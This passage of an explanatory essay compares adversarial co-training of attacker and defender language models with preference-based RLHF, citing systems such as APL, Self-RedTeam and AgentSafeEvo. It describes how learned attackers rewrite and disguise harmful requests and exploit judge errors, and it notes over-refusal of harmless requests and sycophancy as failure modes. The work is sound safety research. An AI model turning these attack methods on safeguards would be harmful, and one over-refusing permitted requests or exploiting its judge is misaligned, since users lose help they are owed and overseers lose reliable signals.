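AgentSafeEvo may also suffer less from collapse. Its seeds specify a scenario, an intent and a set of tools, which forces some variety, and the attacker's fine-tuning covered 13 subtypes of attack. However, Wang and colleagues don't report a measure of how varied the attacks remained, and joint training lasted only 120 steps. MAGIC's attacker was still stronger than an untrained one at step 150 but far weaker by step 300. The two systems count steps differently, but AgentSafeEvo's training could have ended before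 a similar decline began.

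## How co-training differs from RLHF, point by point

AgentSafeEvo, DACE and the earlier language-model systems share many techniques with preference-based RLHF. The main difference is that an attacker supplies many of the prompts and learns from the results. The table compares one round of RLHF with a typical co-training run.

| | Preference-based RLHF | Adversarial co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | A dataset collected beforehand | An attacker that rewrites seed prompts or writes whole tasks |
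| What training optimises | One model's predicted preference score, minus a KL penalty | Two models' conflicting rewards, usually each minus a KL penalty |
| What stays fixed | Prompts, reward model and reference model | Seeds, reference models and usually the judge |
| What the optimum promises | The best trade-off between predicted preference and staying near the reference model | In the idealised games, safety against the worst attack, as the judge defines safety |
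| Typical failures | Over-optimisation of the reward, sycophancy | Weak or repetitive attacks, over-refusal, forgetting, exploitation of the judge |
| Values taught | Anything that affects which answer people prefer | Mainly resistance to specified failures, without refusing harmless requests |
| Main extra cost | Human comparisons | Generating and judging attacks |

Some of these differences come from the attacker and others from the way the judge scores responses. A developer can change either without changing the other.

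### How the attacker directs the defender's learning

Suppose a developer has a fixed set of harmful requests, of which 99% are plain and 1% are disguised. The model responds unsafely to 5% of the plain requests and 80% of the disguised ones. A safe response scores +1 and an unsafe one −1, so the model averages 0.90 on plain requests, −0.60 on disguised ones and 0.885 overall.

Fixing every disguised failure would raise the score on disguised requests by 1.60, but the overall average by only 0.016, because disguised requests make up 1% of the set. Fixing every plain failure would raise the score on plain requests by 0.10 and the overall average by 0.099. Training therefore improves the overall average about six times as much by fixing plain failures, even though the model is far weaker against disguised requests.

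If an attacker can choose the form of each request, and disguised requests succeed 80% of the time while plain ones succeed 5% of the time, the attacker learns to send more disguised ones. This changes how much the defender gains from each kind of improvement.

| Share of requests that are disguised | Gain from fixing every disguised failure | Gain from fixing every plain failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.099 |
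| 10% | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 1.600 | 0 |

The two gains are equal when about 6% of the requests are disguised, so even a small change in how often the attacker disguises requests can change what is most worth learning. It can also affect whether training favors a trade-off. For example, an update might cut disguised failures from 80% to 10% but raise plain failures from 5% to 6%. On the fixed set, this lowers the average reward by about 0.006, so training would tend to move away from the update. Against an attacker that sends only disguised requests, the same update raises the average reward by 1.40.

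Once the disguised failure rate falls below 5%, plain requests succeed more often than disguised ones, and an attacker that still tries both will return to plain requests. The defender then gains most from fixing plain failures, until it again fails more often on disguised requests. As the attacker adapts, it concentrates the training data wherever the defender currently fails most. In a fixed set, the proportions stay at 99 to 1 however much the model improves.

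Real systems usually limit the attacker's freedom. Liu and colleagues leave half of Self-RedTeam's harmful seeds unchanged, so the defender keeps training on plain requests even if the attacker stops sending them. With the numbers above, fixing the disguised failures would then be worth at most 0.80, and fixing the plain ones would still be worth 0.05.

A larger possible gain doesn't guarantee that the defender can achieve it through training. If each disguised request has an 80% chance of succeeding, a group of eight responses contains both safe and unsafe ones 83% of the time, and GRPO can learn from the difference. But the average would also be 80% if four in five requests always succeeded and the fifth never did. Each group would then be all safe or all unsafe, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Chenxu Wang and colleagues designed AgentSafeEvo's task weighting with this problem in mind.

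### The ideal defender doesn't depend on the attacker

In theory, the attacker has no effect on what the best defender would be. The formula for RLHF's optimal model gives the best distribution of responses to each prompt separately, regardless of how often the prompt occurs. Paulus and colleagues note that the ideal defender in AdvGame is also independent of the attacker.

RLHF and co-training would produce the same defender if they used the same reward and reference model, and if the defender could learn a separate response to every possible prompt and trained on all of them for long enough.

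Real models use one set of parameters for all prompts and have a limited training budget, so the frequency of a prompt affects how well the model learns to handle it. A disguise that is missing from the dataset has no direct influence on training. The attacker determines which parts of the ideal solution the model learns with limited training.

This is a good reason to think of co-training mainly as a way to choose inputs and RLHF mainly as a way to score outputs, and to doubt that they are rivals. Liu and colleagues contrast self-play with RLHF, which they describe as optimising models against static, human-curated data. That fairly describes the usual prompts, but a learned preference score would also work with prompts from an attacker.

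### Four combinations of prompts and rewards

*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines human preferences with a learning attacker, which is the least common combination. The table compares this method, APL, with the other main cases. A "checkable" reward here means a verdict on whether a specified failure or success occurred.

| | Preference reward | Checkable reward |
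|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Standard RLHF, DPO, SPPO | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code; Self-RedTeam's defender-only baseline |
| Adversarial prompts | APL, AdvGame | GPT-Red's injections, Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, AgentSafeEvo, DACE |

The boundary between the columns is blurred. A program can check whether a response contains a PIN, but Self-RedTeam relies on a classifier to judge whether a response is harmful. AdvGame's comparisons come from a language model, so human preferences affect them only indirectly. AdvGRPO and GPT-Red's jailbreak training use rubrics, which fall between the two columns.

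The loss function doesn't determine the column either. SEAS, for example, uses DPO's loss on pairs that a safety classifier has labelled.

APL starts from 42,537 prompts in a public dataset of human judgments about harmlessness. Each prompt has two answers, one that the labeller preferred and one that the labeller rejected. The attacker writes eight variants of a prompt, and the trainer gives each variant x′ the score

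R(x′) = log(π(rejected|x′) / π(preferred|x′)) − 0.2 · log(π_ref(rejected|x′) / π_ref(preferred|x′))

where π is the current defender and π_ref the reference model. A variant scores highly if it makes the defender favour the rejected answer, with a deduction if the reference model favours it too. The attacker then trains with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring variant over the lowest-scoring one. The defender trains with DPO on the highest-scoring variant, paired with the two original answers. The human judgments stay the same throughout, and only the prompts change.

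Developers can also combine the methods by mixing different kinds of training task. Wallace and colleagues added ordinary post-training tasks to GPT-Red's own training to keep it honest and good at following instructions. OpenAI also mixes GPT-Red's attacks into the wider training of its products, so co-training supplements the usual methods, at least at this company.

### Why a narrow test suits a contest

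One could in principle reward an attacker for prompts on which the defender's answers get low preference scores, but Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

For example, suppose the defender's answer to prompt A scores 1 and the best possible answer scores 2. For prompt B, the scores are 4 and 8. An attacker that looks for low scores picks A, even though the defender has more room to improve on B. If the reward model had added 5 to every score for A, it would predict exactly the same human choices, but the attacker would now pick B. RLHF with fixed prompts avoids this problem because it only has to rank answers to the same prompt. A trained reward model may be fairly consistent across prompts, but its training loss doesn't require it.

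Scores on a narrow safety test can be compared across requests, because almost every harmful request has a safe response, if only a refusal, and so a best possible score of +1. A score of −1 therefore means that the defender made an avoidable mistake. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the actual one, so an attacker that minimises the defender's score on such a test also maximises regret. This doesn't always hold, because some attacks, such as the request for deeply nested brackets in GPT-Red's training, exploit a limit of skill more than a lapse in safety.

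For helpfulness, someone would first have to estimate how good an answer could be. Zong and colleagues describe training methods that get such an estimate from a stronger reference and choose tasks on which the agent lags behind it. But a developer training its best model may have no stronger reference to use. APL avoids the need for an estimate because it compares two answers to the same prompt, so any constant added to both scores cancels.

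Optimising for the worst case seems better suited to preventing leaks than to improving tone. A leaked PIN does the same damage however good the assistant's other answers were, so it makes sense to search for the prompt that causes the leak. A slightly stiff reply matters much less if the next hundred are good. People also disagree about tone, and an attacker could concentrate on requests for which no answer pleases everyone. The defender might then learn bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes, although the language-model experiments described here have not tested this.

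*CHASE* (2026) gives the defender a minimum reward for refusing a harmful prompt and a bonus for how well it responds. A language model scores the bonus, weighting the quality of the refusal at 0.7 and how well the response redirects the user to safe and constructive information at 0.3. About half of the roughly 1,600 training prompts are plain requests that the defender already refuses, so its responses to these differ only in the bonus they earn. The other half are the attacker's successful rewrites, which the defender learns to refuse.

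Most co-training systems use a narrow test, so they teach a narrower set of values than RLHF can. They can still preserve what a model learned in earlier training. Yu and colleagues found that DACE models' scores on general knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same, while their AlpacaEval win rates rose by two to three percentage points. But the AlpacaEval score of Self-RedTeam's standard Llama model fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Neither system directly rewards better writing or a more suitable tone.

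AdvGame's judge also rates the more helpful response to a benign prompt higher, which may explain why its defenders improved on difficult user requests. How broadly a defender improves therefore depends more on the judge than on the presence of an attacker. For example, an attacker would not have been rewarded for exposing GPT-4o's sycophancy if the judge had counted flattery as a good answer.

### What co-training leaves in place

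Most co-training systems use the same judge throughout training, and the attacker can increase the effect of that judge's mistakes on the reward. Suppose a check wrongly marks every Chinese response as a violation, and 1% of the prompts in a fixed dataset require Chinese responses. On a reward scale from −1 to +1, the error can change the average reward by at most 0.02. If an attacker generates only prompts that require Chinese responses, the same error can change the average by up to 2. GPT-Red's attackers found a very similar fault. A defender trained heavily on such cases might learn to avoid Chinese altogether.

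The opposite error, in which the judge misses a kind of harmful response, is harder to notice. Because the reward is zero-sum, the defender earns full reward for giving that response and the attacker earns nothing. The attacker then has an incentive to avoid the prompts that produce it, so training won't expose the problem. This makes it risky to treat a falling attack success rate during training as evidence of safety, even when the attacker is strong.

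Some systems change or remove the judge. TriPlay-RL trains its evaluator during the game. In reinforcement learning from preferences, Zong and colleagues describe PEBBLE, which rescores all of an agent's stored experience whenever its reward model changes. APL removes the separate judge and uses the defender's own probabilities for answers that people have already compared. In a variant of APL that used a reward model to select the attacks, plain harmful requests succeeded against the finished defender 22.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the standard version. An outdated or mistaken human label would still mislead both versions.

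Co-training also keeps the KL penalty, which usually ties the defender to the strengths and weaknesses of a model that has already been through RLHF. Yuanfu Wang and colleagues tried four coefficients for the defender's penalty, from 0.01 to 0.3, and found that weaker penalties consistently produced less harmful models.

When co-training starts from a model already trained with RLHF, it is hard to tell what co-training could achieve alone. Liu and colleagues present their Llama model without refusals as evidence that Self-RedTeam can work as a standalone method of safety training. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against this model fell from 99.1% to 24.0%. But the model also answered fewer of the disguised benign requests (80.6%, down from 99.2%), and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 19.7% to 16.3%. Moreover, only its refusals had been removed before co-training, so it still had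 the conversational ability from its earlier training.

*CHASE* depends even more on the starting model, because it leaves benign prompts out of the defender's training. It trains a small adapter to refuse disguised requests and relies on the frozen original parameters to preserve helpfulness. This can only work if the starting model is already helpful and the adapter doesn't interfere too much.

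### What the attacker costs

RLHF needs people, or a model that imitates their choices, to compare answers. Co-training replaces much of that labour with computation. Each seed in AgentSafeEvo requires 40 attempts by the defender, each of which may involve several tool calls, and 80 verdicts from a judge model more than three times the defender's size.

A larger attacker costs more but may make the defender more robust. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one of its own size. Developers can spread the cost of an attacker over several models, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

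### The missing comparison with a full RLHF run

No published study appears to compare co-training with a full preference-based run that uses the same compute. Several ablations come close to this comparison in different ways.

Self-RedTeam has the comparison most closely matched for training time. Self-play and defender-only training took almost the same time on Llama when both included fine-tuning, and self-play gave the lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak. This is fairly good evidence that spending some of the training time on an attacker can make the defender more robust to disguised requests. But the defender-only baseline learned from a safety classifier on fixed prompts, so the experiment compares ways of choosing prompts and doesn't include preference-based RLHF.

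APL offers a closer comparison with preference training because its baseline is DPO on the same human comparisons. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first three columns show attack success rates on HarmBench. Another language model wrote the rewrites. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Rewritten requests | GCG | Harmless requests refused |
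|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 46.3% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| DPO on the original prompts | 32.5% | 33.0% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| APL with a frozen attacker | 31.3% | 30.5% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| APL with a learning attacker | 11.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

In APL, the frozen attacker added little to DPO, while the learning attacker cut the success rate on plain requests by about two-thirds. In AdvGame, by contrast, a frozen attacker produced most of the safety gain. But APL's defender, unlike AdvGame's, never trains on its own new responses. It trains on the same pairs of human-labelled answers throughout, so better prompts may be its only source of new information.

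The safer model also refused twice as many harmless requests as the original model. One possible cause is that the dataset covered only harmlessness, and Yuanfu Wang and colleagues say the method's effect on helpfulness is still untested. Another is that the attacker's score doesn't check whether a variant keeps the original meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the defender may learn to give the old refusal to a question it should answer.

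The advantage was much smaller on Llama 3, which was already fairly safe. Plain requests succeeded 6.3% of the time after either DPO or APL, and GCG succeeded 16.3% of the time after DPO and 13.8% after APL. The paper doesn't say that the DPO and APL runs used equal compute, and APL also has to generate and score its variants and train the attacker.

AgentSafeEvo better isolates the value of the attacker's learning, because its frozen attacker also writes new tasks throughout. But both runs used the same kind of reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about RLHF.

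AdvGame roughly compares changing the inputs with changing how the judge scores the outputs. On Qwen, having the judge score each response separately reduced safety more than freezing the attacker so that it stopped learning. But the frozen attacker still wrote adversarial prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure the full effect of replacing those prompts with a fixed dataset.

A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and give the RLHF run the extra compute that co-training uses for attacks. It would then measure how well each model resists a newly trained attacker and how much people like its answers to ordinary requests.
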